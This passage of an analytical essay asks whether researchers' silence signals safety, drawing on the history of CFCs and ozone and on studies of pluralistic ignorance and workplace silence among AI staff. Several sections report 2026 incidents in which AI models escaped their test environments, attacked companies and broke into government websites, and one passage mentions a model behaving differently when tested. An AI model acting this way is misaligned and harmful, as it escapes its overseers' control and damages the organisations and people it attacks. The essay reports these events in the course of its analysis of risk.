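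The evidence that AI follows MacKenzie's pattern is weak. O'Donovan and colleagues say that their survey supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment", with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. But their main comparison is between AI researchers and the British public, which is weak evidence about differences in distance within the field. Their respondents in companies were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about AI, although many of those companies would not have been building the most advanced models. Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at AI developers are more concerned fits the pattern better, but the pattern predicts that the people closest to the technology will have doubts, not that they will be alarmed. Researchers could test the pattern properly by surveying people who evaluate the most advanced models, people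 who build products on them and people who work on unrelated AI. They could ask each group how sure it is that the models can be controlled, and compare the spread of the answers.

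## CFCs: a hazard that went unexamined for four decades

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases made of only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators from about 1930, and later in spray cans, car air conditioners and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which is high in the atmosphere and absorbs the Sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody warned of this until 1974, because nobody had worked out what happened to the gases after they escaped.

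### What "safe" meant in 1930

Household refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which are toxic and corrosive, or on butane, which burns easily. General Motors asked Thomas Midgley, who had developed leaded petrol for the company, to find something safer. Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?* reports that he assessed candidates for toxicity, flammability and corrosiveness, and had the first CFC within three days. He inhaled some of it when he presented it to the American Chemical Society in 1930. EBSCO's *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas* credits the new gas with making mass production of refrigerators and air conditioners possible.

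Midgley's test results were correct. Someone in 1960 who had never heard of a leaking CFC refrigerator poisoning a family could reasonably conclude that the gas was not poisonous, because doctors would have noticed the deaths. That person had also heard nothing about damage to the ozone layer, but this was not evidence of safety, because nobody was checking for such damage.

Midgley could hardly have checked either. In 1930 the physicist Sydney Chapman had only just explained how sunlight creates and destroys ozone through reactions between different forms of oxygen. Rowland writes in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (2006) that scientists discovered the chain reactions through which other substances destroy ozone only in the second half of the twentieth century.

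Midgley chose the most inert gas he could find, and that inertness made CFCs dangerous. Because they hardly react with anything, CFCs do not burn, corrode pipes or poison people, but for the same reason hardly anything removes them from the air, so they last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

### "No conceivable hazard"

In the late 1950s James Lovelock, a British scientist who later worked alone in a home laboratory, designed a detector that could find a few molecules of a gas among a trillion molecules of air. In 1970 he used it to find CFCs in air reaching western Ireland from the Atlantic. He then took it on a voyage from England to Antarctica and found CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, in every air sample.

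Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* describes a 1971 meeting between Lovelock and Ray McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at DuPont, the world's largest producer. Lovelock had estimated how much of the gas was in the air, and McCarthy estimated how much had ever escaped into it. The two figures were about the same, so almost none of it had broken down.

Lovelock wanted to use CFCs to trace the movement of air. In his 1973 paper in *Nature*, he wrote that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard". An explicit denial from the person who knew most about where the gases were would normally be better evidence than silence. But he had measured where they went without measuring their effects there. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, he made the remark because he did not want to stir up environmentalists. If so, his readers may have mistaken an attempt to avoid controversy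 for a scientific finding.

Chemists in industry came closer. In September 1971 H. G. Bryce of 3M, which made other fluorinated chemicals, wrote a memo to colleagues about a claim that nothing in nature removed such compounds from the environment. *Ecological Aspects of Fluorocarbons* (Bryce, 1971) lists several processes that might. One was that the compounds would probably lose their chlorine in the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong. Bryce wrote that ozone would attack the remaining fragments, but he did not discuss whether the fragments might attack the ozone. He concluded that nobody had determined how significant these processes were.

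The CFC industry also paid for research into the environmental effects of its products between 1970 and 1974. Richard Ward, a DuPont chemist, described the results in a trade journal article, *The Future of Fluorocarbons* (1976). One team found that CFCs played no part in smog, and another found that energetic ultraviolet light could break them down, so the researchers could expect CFCs to release chlorine at high altitudes. According to Ward, this chlorine was expected in early 1974 to turn into chloride and eventually return harmlessly to the oceans, and the "environmental impact appeared negligible."

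So the makers had investigated, but stopped one step before finding the hazard. Ward's account was given after the fact and comes from a company defending its product, but he had little reason to invent a story in which the makers nearly found the hazard and missed it.

### How Molina and Rowland found the hazard

F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements in 1972 and wondered what eventually happened to such a stable gas. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which had funded his work on radioactivity for 17 years, let him study the question if he moved money from his other projects. Mario Molina, who had just finished a doctorate in laser chemistry, joined him in 1973 and picked this problem from several that Rowland offered. Neither man had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry or had set out to look for a danger.

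They began with the three ways the lower atmosphere usually removes a gas. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine, rain washes out soluble ones, and a reactive fragment of water called hydroxyl attacks nearly all compounds that contain carbon–hydrogen bonds. CFCs are transparent, barely dissolve in water and have no such bonds, so none of these processes removes them.

The gas therefore drifts around for decades, and some of it rises to about 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone and more than 98% of the atmosphere. There it meets ultraviolet light that ozone and oxygen block lower down. For CFC-11, the reaction is:

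CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

At this point Molina and Rowland had answered their original question. The gas breaks up in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that contains most of the ozone. They then asked what happened to the loose chlorine atom, and found that it would almost always react with ozone first:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a free oxygen atom, which could otherwise have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine atom to start again. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst that destroys ozone without being used up.

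A chlorine atom occasionally reacts with methane instead of ozone and forms hydrogen chloride. If the chlorine stayed in that form, each atom would destroy only about 1,000 ozone molecules. But hydroxyl reacts with the hydrogen chloride and frees the chlorine to destroy more ozone. *A Mystery Solved* gives the final estimate as up to 100,000 ozone molecules per chlorine atom. Before Molina and Rowland recognised the cycle, they too had calculated that the loss of ozone would be negligible.

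They published in June 1974, less than a year after Molina took up the problem. Their calculations implied that if production continued at the 1972 rate, the world would eventually lose 10% or more of its ozone. They called for a worldwide ban.

### The makers ask for time

Manufacturers replied that nobody had found chlorine in the upper atmosphere and that the matter needed more research. In June 1975 DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by campaigners, a trade magazine a few weeks later quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

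Ward made a better case for waiting. He calculated that delaying a decision until 1978 would reduce the world's ozone by at most another 0.5%. Spray cans in the United States accounted for about 0.1%. Ozone thins naturally towards the equator, so he compared this loss to moving eight miles south. Ward acknowledged that his figures assumed the theory's model was correct, but the model lacked the reactions that later opened a hole over Antarctica.

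Early measurements supported part of the theory. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere and found that CFC-11 decreased with height almost exactly as Molina and Rowland had predicted. That year the World Meteorological Organization issued what NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* describes as the first international warning of a substantial decrease in ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

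Concern then faded. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that in 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences reduced its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, from earlier estimates of 10% or more. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes. The Academy's lower forecast was far better evidence of low risk than the silence of the 1960s, because its scientists had studied the question. Even so, they did not foresee the severe ozone loss over Antarctica that British researchers reported in 1985.

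### The hole and the satellite

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had dropped sharply every spring in recent years. The October average had fallen from at least 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. One hundred Dobson units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978.

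Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, described as a myth the popular story that NASA's software threw out the low readings as errors, so nobody there saw the hole until the British had announced it. He did so in a letter to the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who had tried to trace the story and printed the letter in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters blamed a television interview in which a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing the data gave a wrong answer.

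The software marked readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect but kept them. According to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), slow computers had put the team about nine months behind, so it did not process the October 1983 readings until the following summer. Staff then noticed a sudden jump in the number of suspect values over Antarctica and compared them with measurements from the American station at the South Pole, which showed a normal 300 units.

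The South Pole figures were wrong, because the operators had measured the wrong wavelengths of light. The British figures would have exposed the mistake, but the Survey did not send them to the international archive. New measurements from the South Pole matched the satellite data in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference scheduled for the following August, and Farman's paper came out before the conference took place.

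Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but there is also documentary evidence. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Schmidt, 2017) reproduces the summary submitted to the conference. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, had often repeated the popular version and now blames poor communication between separate groups of researchers.

Farman was less forgiving. In an oral history that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's readings "but no-one was looking at it". The conference summary shows that someone was looking by 1984, but Farman had a point when he complained that agencies would spend millions on a satellite and not pay one person to look at its results.

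In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellite data could confirm the low readings. The centre worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that his question reached the satellite team in Maryland, which had not yet processed the relevant data. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed.

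For most of a year, scientists in three countries had evidence of the hole while the public heard almost nothing. None of them appears to have been hiding it. They were checking their instruments, or had told people who did not see the significance. This silence occurred because people did not recognize the evidence or pass it on, and because there had not yet been enough time for a report to arrive, as Goldberg's condition requires. The earlier silence had come from a failure to search.

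The hole also showed how incomplete the 1974 theory was. Scientists had expected the first clear losses at about 40 kilometres, with total ozone falling by only about 1% per decade. Instead, most of the ozone between roughly 14 and 22 kilometres over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Chlorine compounds react quickly on clouds that form there in the extreme cold of winter, and returning sunlight then frees the chlorine. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 found very high levels of chlorine monoxide at the same heights as the missing ozone, which settled the main dispute about the cause.

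Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, on 16 September 1987 (University of Leicester, *Ozone and CFC's*), 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Maxwell and Briscoe think the ozone hole broke a political stalemate. Bhartia and McPeters say it arguably had no direct influence on the signing, though it helped persuade the public and politicians to accept the phase-out. The hole can't have started the diplomacy, since 20 countries had signed a framework convention on the ozone layer two months before Farman's paper.

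### Who was in a position to see it

By early 1974 several groups of specialists each had part of the answer.

| Group | What they knew | What they were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration engineers | CFCs do not burn, corrode or poison | What happens to the gas after it escapes |
| Lovelock | CFCs are everywhere, and hardly any have broken down | What they do when they break down |
| Chemists working for industry | Ultraviolet light would release their chlorine at high altitude | The cycle in which chlorine destroys ozone |
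| Scientists studying volcanoes and rocket exhaust | Chlorine could destroy ozone in a cycle | CFCs as a large source of chlorine |

The scientists in the last row, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had considered chlorine from volcanic eruptions and the planned Space Shuttle. If they had talked to Bryce at 3M, the three might have identified the hazard before Molina and Rowland did.

Ozone specialists were not much more likely to spot the hazard. At a 1969 symposium one of them, Hans Dütsch, listed 17 reactions involving only hydrogen and oxygen, and called them the only ones "of importance under stratospheric conditions". If asked about CFCs, he would probably have given a confident but wrong answer. Recognizing the hazard took someone who knew how light breaks up molecules, had heard about Lovelock's measurements and was free to spend months on a question outside their field.

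The danger of the gases depended on the chemistry of the stratosphere. That was not their makers' subject, though the makers knew more than anyone about producing and handling the gases and were the obvious people for the public to trust. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist who had studied ozone for the US government, joined DuPont in 1983, as he told a congressional committee (McFarland 2007). That was nine years after the warning and more than fifty after Midgley's discovery. In 1986 he and a colleague modelled the effects of growing production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

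DuPont then announced that it saw no immediate hazard in current emissions but thought it prudent to limit them worldwide. The company also had a commercial reason to support limits, which weakens the announcement as evidence of danger. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs and to face less competition.

Before 1973, the likelihood ratio of silence about CFCs and ozone was close to 1. Suppose someone in 1960 thought there was a 10% chance that the gases were doing serious damage high in the atmosphere, and a 2% chance that any such damage would have been discovered and announced by then. Assuming no chance of a false alarm, thirty years of silence should have lowered the estimate from 10% to about 9.8%. Another thirty years of silence would have lowered it just as little if still nobody was looking.

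The speed of events after 1973 makes this reading more convincing. Molina and Rowland found an answer and published it within months of asking the right question. If scientists had known about the danger and kept quiet, we would expect to find suppressed findings, or experts who had privately agreed with them. The 3M memo is the nearest thing to either, and its author had not seen the danger. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* treats ozone holes as surprises that came from ignorance, which it distinguishes from scientific uncertainty. Researchers who are uncertain can at least say what they are unsure about. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman, whose team found the hole, credited the world's escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

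Research on chemicals still leaves large gaps. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, Grandjean counted articles published between 2000 and 2009 in 78 journals on toxicology, public health and the environment. Lead, whose dangers were already thoroughly documented, appeared in 8,926. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that US regulators had listed as especially in need of study appeared 352 times in total, and five of them did not appear at all. Taking the lack of bad news about those five as reassurance would repeat the mistake of trusting the silence about CFCs in 1960.

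Unlike the chemists of 1960, some AI researchers have asked whether their technology could cause a catastrophe. The CFC case more closely matches dangers that would depend on banks or power companies. Most machine learning researchers have studied these institutions as little as refrigeration engineers had studied the stratosphere.

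## Whether worried researchers would speak

Scientists were silent about CFCs and the ozone layer before 1974 because nobody knew of the danger. A worried AI researcher, by contrast, has looked at the hazard, thinks it may be real, and has to decide whether to say so. In 2015, Russell remarked that some senior people were privately concerned, which suggests that at least a few had decided not to speak. Their reasons matter because silence kept for some reasons would mislead outsiders much more than silence kept for others.

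### Waiting for someone else to look worried

Princeton University's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes a teacher who finishes a confusing lecture and asks for questions. All the students are lost, but each sees the others sitting calmly and assumes the others understood, so nobody raises a hand. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately hold a view that each thinks the others reject.

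In the late 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. According to *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of people who were alone left to report it. When three people waited together, at least one of them reported it in only 38% of groups. Only 10% of subjects reported it when they waited with two of the experimenters' assistants, who ignored the smoke.

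If people in groups of three had each behaved as people do alone, at least one would have reported the smoke 98% of the time. Suppose nobody reports smoke that isn't there, and a caretaker outside thinks there is a 10% chance of smoke in the room. He should lower his estimate to 2.7% if one person is inside and says nothing, but only to 6.4% if three people are inside and none of them says anything. The silence of three people is weaker evidence of safety than the silence of one, because each of the three takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

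The effect also comes partly from diffusion of responsibility, where each person in a group may hope that someone else will act. An AI researcher could easily assume that her company's safety team will raise the alarm if there is reason to.

Krueger's account of his early years in the field is the clearest description of pluralistic ignorance about AI risk. There is also survey evidence that AI researchers misjudge each other's views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), the survey that asked computational linguistics researchers about a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, also asked them to predict how everyone else would answer. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling up models could solve real-world problems, and underestimated how many valued insights from linguistics and other disciplines. If researchers misjudge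 what their colleagues think about the field's methods, they could easily misjudge what their colleagues think about extinction. But this evidence is only indirect, because the errors the paper highlights are about methods. A direct test would ask researchers for their own probability of extinction and for their guess at the median answer.

If pluralistic ignorance is the problem, telling people what their peers think should help. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) tested this with first-year students, most of whom believed that their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they themselves were. Some students discussed this misperception, while others discussed how to make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

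Grace's surveys have similarly made AI researchers' views public since the first one found a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. If pluralistic ignorance were the main cause of researchers' silence, many should have started talking soon afterwards, but most of the public warnings came in 2023 and 2026. Perhaps few researchers read the results, but Peter McCluskey, in *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), had already judged that pluralistic ignorance was out of date as an explanation. He thought it might have been the main one until leading researchers began to express their uncertainty in public.

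### Fear of being alone

People can also keep quiet because they correctly judge that most of their colleagues disagree with them. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann developed a theory of this after the 1965 West German election. AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence* explains that the two main parties were about even in voting intentions, yet people's expectations of who would win swung sharply. Noelle-Neumann argued that people fear isolation and watch which opinions are gaining ground. Those who feel outnumbered say less, which makes their side look even smaller, so more of them fall silent.

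In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi supports the basic idea with a classic experiment by Solomon Asch. Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth, after several of his assistants had given the same wrong answer. Almost nobody got this wrong alone, but in the group people gave the wrong answer on about a third of such trials. When one other person gave the right answer, they erred about a quarter as often.

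Evidence about real opinions is weaker. When Pew Research Center asked Americans about the government surveillance programme that Edward Snowden had exposed, 86% were willing to discuss it in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it on those sites. People who thought their colleagues agreed with them were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation about it at work. *Perceptions of Opinion "Climates" and Willingness to Discuss the Issue of Abortion*, an older survey of 432 people in Madison, Wisconsin, found that people who agreed with the national majority were more willing to talk to a stranger, but the pattern did not hold for another way of expressing an opinion. Fuchs et al. (1991), in *Determinanten öffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, found no link between people's willingness to speak in public and whether they thought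 they were in the majority.

The spiral of silence is a plausible explanation for a quiet field, but it doesn't necessarily operate wherever a minority exists. The events of September 2026 look a little like Asch's experiment with an ally. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). But Hubinger may not have needed an ally, because more than a thousand employees had already signed the July statement and AI models had recently attacked real companies.

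### Caution, reputation and money

Scientists who speak up can still understate what they think. In 2007 the climate scientist James Hansen called this "scientific reticence". In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues reviewed studies that compared climate scientists' predictions with later measurements. Several important changes, such as the rise in sea level, had outpaced the main projections, and overestimates were less common. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it comes from scientific norms of restraint and detachment, which lead scientists to hold dramatic predictions to a higher standard than dull ones.

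Brysse and colleagues describe a case from early 1992, when NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic, as one had over Antarctica. The weather turned warmer, no hole opened that spring, and critics accused the scientists of alarmism. A scientist who remembered this might understandably word the next warning more carefully. But Brysse and colleagues discussed selected cases and offered their idea as a hypothesis for others to test, without counting how often scientists in general understate a danger.

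Reticence also doesn't fully explain silence, because a reticent scientist usually says something. A listener who wants to allow for reticence should consider that a mild warning may reflect strong concern. There seems to be no comparable review for AI. The superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics made the same kind of error without having scientific norms to obey, so people can underestimate a change without being reticent.

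There is more direct evidence that researchers fear for the field's funding. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, recounts that after he and a co-author wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried about how such a publication might affect the future development and funding of AI research. These researchers may not have been worried about malevolent AI, but a junior researcher who received such a message from people who might review her grant applications would have a good reason to choose another topic.

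Yampolskiy also collects words that critics have used for people who worry about AI, including "crazy", "luddite" and "paranoid". A researcher might reasonably want to avoid being called these things. But his own paper calls some critics "AI risk deniers" and compares them to people who deny climate change, which could discourage a sceptic from explaining her doubts.

He puts more weight on conflicts of interest. An AI researcher's salary, share options and reputation all depend on AI development continuing unobstructed, and he thinks this makes it hard for her to accept that her product may be unsafe. If he is right, the problem is that researchers fail to recognize the danger, not that they hide their worries about it. A researcher who has persuaded herself that there is no danger would give the same reassuring answer in an anonymous survey.

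### Warnings inside companies

In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term organisational silence for a workforce that withholds its concerns from management. They traced it to managers who fear negative feedback and believe that they know best. Such managers leave few ways to raise a concern and react badly when someone does, until employees come to believe collectively that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. That paper was theoretical, but three years later they and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers.

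Forty people are a small sample, and their concerns were ordinary work concerns. But there are examples of both beliefs at OpenAI. Months before the company's models escaped from their tests and attacked other organisations in 2026, two employees e-mailed top executives to warn that security was inadequate. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time. The public didn't hear about the warning until late September, so until then outsiders couldn't distinguish it from silence.

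Employees have also had reason to think that speaking up could get them fired. In early October OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026), they say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. In January the company had fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it fired her for "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Her concerns included child safety but not extinction.

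Outsiders cannot tell who is right about these dismissals, and a colleague who is deciding whether to speak has to guess too. If she thinks there is even a one in five chance that the company punished these people for what they said, she may keep quiet. The effect presumably differs between companies. While leading teams at Anthropic, Hubinger and Samuel Marks both said publicly that AI could kill everyone, so a quiet researcher there probably has less to fear from her employer than these OpenAI cases suggest.

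### Contracts and publication rules

Contracts keep some researchers silent. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. Vox had reported that the terms also forbade former staff to mention the agreement. That secrecy made their silence especially misleading, because outsiders who didn't know about the agreement would assume that former employees could speak freely and had nothing bad to say.

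In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report crimes and other violations, and much of what the signatories feared was legal. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms over risk-related criticism and to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts.

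Six of the thirteen signatories in 2024 were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. More than a thousand people signed the July 2026 statement. The two documents asked for different things, and the later one criticised no particular employer, so the increase overstates how much freer staff had become to speak. Still, it is hard to imagine a thousand people signing in 2024.

Companies also control what their researchers publish. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting and could delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Such delays are probably meant mainly to keep methods from competitors, and most of the delayed papers would reveal nothing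 about catastrophic risk. But the delays weaken any inference from what a company's scientists have not published. An industry can also control research on its own product much more tightly, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

### What the law protects

By late 2026 lawmakers had begun to deal with the complaint in the "right to warn" letter that the feared risks were not illegal.

| Place | Measure | Status | Whom it protects |
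|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff responsible for handling serious safety risks, if they report a catastrophic danger |
| US Congress | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025 | AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even from legal activity |
| US Congress | Amendment to the annual defence bill | Introduced in June 2026 | The same people, plus contractors |
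| European Union | Article 87 of the AI Act | Due to apply from August 2026 | People who report breaches of the Act |

California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high, but it hardly matters for the risks in this report, since human extinction would far exceed it. The limit on who qualifies for protection matters more. Late amendments narrowed this group, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints that the changes weakened the law. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Someone in that job would probably not count as responsible for handling safety risks, as the law requires, even if they knew a lot about them.

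Employees elsewhere in the United States had patchier protection. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model would break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, and warned the government. They think it unclear whether the law would have protected her. The federal statute that covers warnings of a substantial and specific danger applies only to government employees, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. The bills in Congress would close this gap, but they had not become law as of August 2026.

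Even the stronger American bills mainly protect people who report to a manager or to the authorities. An employee who uses these channels may do a lot of good without the public learning of it. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger. But Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act, so a worried employee still has to connect her fear to a rule her company has broken.

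### Five per cent and a calm face

If these pressures hid a great deal of worry, it should appear when researchers answer in private, and to some extent it does. In 2017 McCluskey pointed out that the median researcher in Grace's first survey gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, yet researchers were divided on whether the problem was important to work on. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, similarly noted after the 2022 survey that the public statements he saw from researchers were far calmer than the probabilities they had given.

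Social pressure can explain why researchers say different things in private and in public. But the two answers that seem to conflict in the 2016 survey were both given privately, on the same questionnaire. Respondents estimated the probability of disaster, and most called work on badly aligned AI goals less valuable than other work in the field. Someone who hides her fears at conferences has no reason to hide them on such a questionnaire, so social pressure cannot be the main reason that researchers gave the problem a low priority.

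Perhaps the researchers did not mean the numbers seriously. McCluskey guessed that 10 or 20% of the paradox came from people who read "extremely bad" as something much milder than extinction, such as AI researchers losing their jobs. The later surveys make this less likely, because the median was no lower when the question was specifically about extinction or something similar. It is more plausible that many researchers distrust abstract arguments about technology that does not yet exist, and have no stable opinion that a number could express. When asked for a probability, they give one and carry on with their work. This fits the finding that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

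McCluskey's favoured explanation was that researchers expected the risks to be easier to deal with later, when they understood AI better. He thought this might account for 30 to 60% of the paradox. This explanation already had one difficulty, since only 26% of respondents thought giving AI the right goals was easier than other problems in the field. But people can think a problem is hard and still see no point in starting on it yet.

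Field's survey supports this explanation. In it, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not require AGI. Others probably meant that somebody should eventually be concerned.

McCluskey also considered whether worrying was worthwhile for a researcher. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 0.01% chance that her own efforts would prevent it, but a 50% chance that she would lose her job if she switched to working on the problem. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving humanity, so switching makes sense only if she values humanity at least 100,000 times as much as her job. With eight billion people alive, that chance is worth 40,000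 expected lives, so an impartial person would switch, but few people are that impartial. Signing a letter is much less of a sacrifice than changing careers, though, so the calculation is a better explanation of why researchers did not work on the problem than of why they did not mention it.

The wave of warnings in 2026 fits more than one of these explanations. Researchers who had been waiting for the danger to come closer would speak when AI started to build its successors and attack companies, and those who had been afraid of their colleagues would speak once enough colleagues had. The warnings count against the idea that nobody meant the numbers, at least for the people who signed the warnings.

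The reasons for silence probably vary between groups. Most researchers in the wider field seem to have been calm because catastrophe felt distant and they had only vague estimates of its probability, rather than because anyone was silencing them. Pressure to stay quiet probably matters more among company staff, who are fewer but know more about the most advanced systems. Neither kind of silence is strong evidence that the risk is low. For example, a researcher who ignored the subject in 2017 because she expected AGI in 2070 had not formed an opinion about whether it would be safe.

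### Rewards for speaking

Researchers also have incentives to voice worry, and these have grown. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts about his resignation. Very few researchers will ever reach that many people with a technical result. Donors such as Open Philanthropy fund research on catastrophic risk, so a worried researcher can now build a career studying it, which was hardly possible in 2010. McCluskey admitted that he and others who write about AI risk are probably influenced by a wish to look as if they are trying to save the world.

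Companies may also benefit from such warnings, because saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is powerful. That motive explains vague talk about the future better than it explains decisions that cost money, such as withholding a product. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into government websites, so the company also needed to repair its reputation.

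Speaking out still had negative consequences in 2026, even for chief executives. Lau and colleagues note that President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" that year and promised not to hinder the industry. After Dario Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman agreed, four paying customers of AI companies sued, alleging that the firms had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

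The rewards for speaking are also uneven. A prominent researcher at a famous company who says publicly that AI may kill everyone can expect headlines, while someone who works on medical imaging at a small university can expect little attention. The more researchers would gain by speaking, the more strongly their silence suggests low concern. Most AI researchers would gain little, so their silence is poor evidence of how concerned they are.

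### Can outsiders trust experts who are under pressure?

Joshi argues that if people face pressure not to share evidence against a claim, everyone should believe the claim less firmly. His example shows that such pressure can mislead people even when nobody is hiding a fear.

Three engineers look after a dam that local politicians are proud of, so nobody likes to cast doubt on it. All three know that the materials are right and the structure is well designed, which are two good reasons to think it will hold. Each also knows one reason for concern that the other two do not. One knows rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that maintenance of the outlet pipe has been poor. If every reason has equal weight, each engineer sees two reasons for confidence and one for concern, and sensibly concludes that the dam will hold. If they pooled what they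 knew, they would see three reasons for concern and two for confidence, and conclude that it would break.

An anonymous poll of these engineers would find no one who expected the dam to fail. This is a more serious problem for the argument from silence than whistleblowers' fear of speaking out, because a survey can reveal opinions that people hide but not conclusions that nobody was in a position to reach. Something similar could happen at an AI company if one team knew that a model behaved differently when tested, another knew that security was weak, and neither wanted to be the one to delay the release.

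Joshi compares the effect of pressure to drawing marbles from a shaken jar. Eight blue marbles and two red ones from the top suggest that most of the marbles are blue, unless the red ones are heavier and tend to sink. He calls pressure a "defeater" for a belief, meaning a reason to hold it less firmly but not necessarily to give it up. He allows that pressure is sometimes useful. For example, experts who know that a small study linking a vaccine to autism is misleading may help the public by discouraging people from spreading it, but only if the experts have been free to share contrary evidence among themselves.

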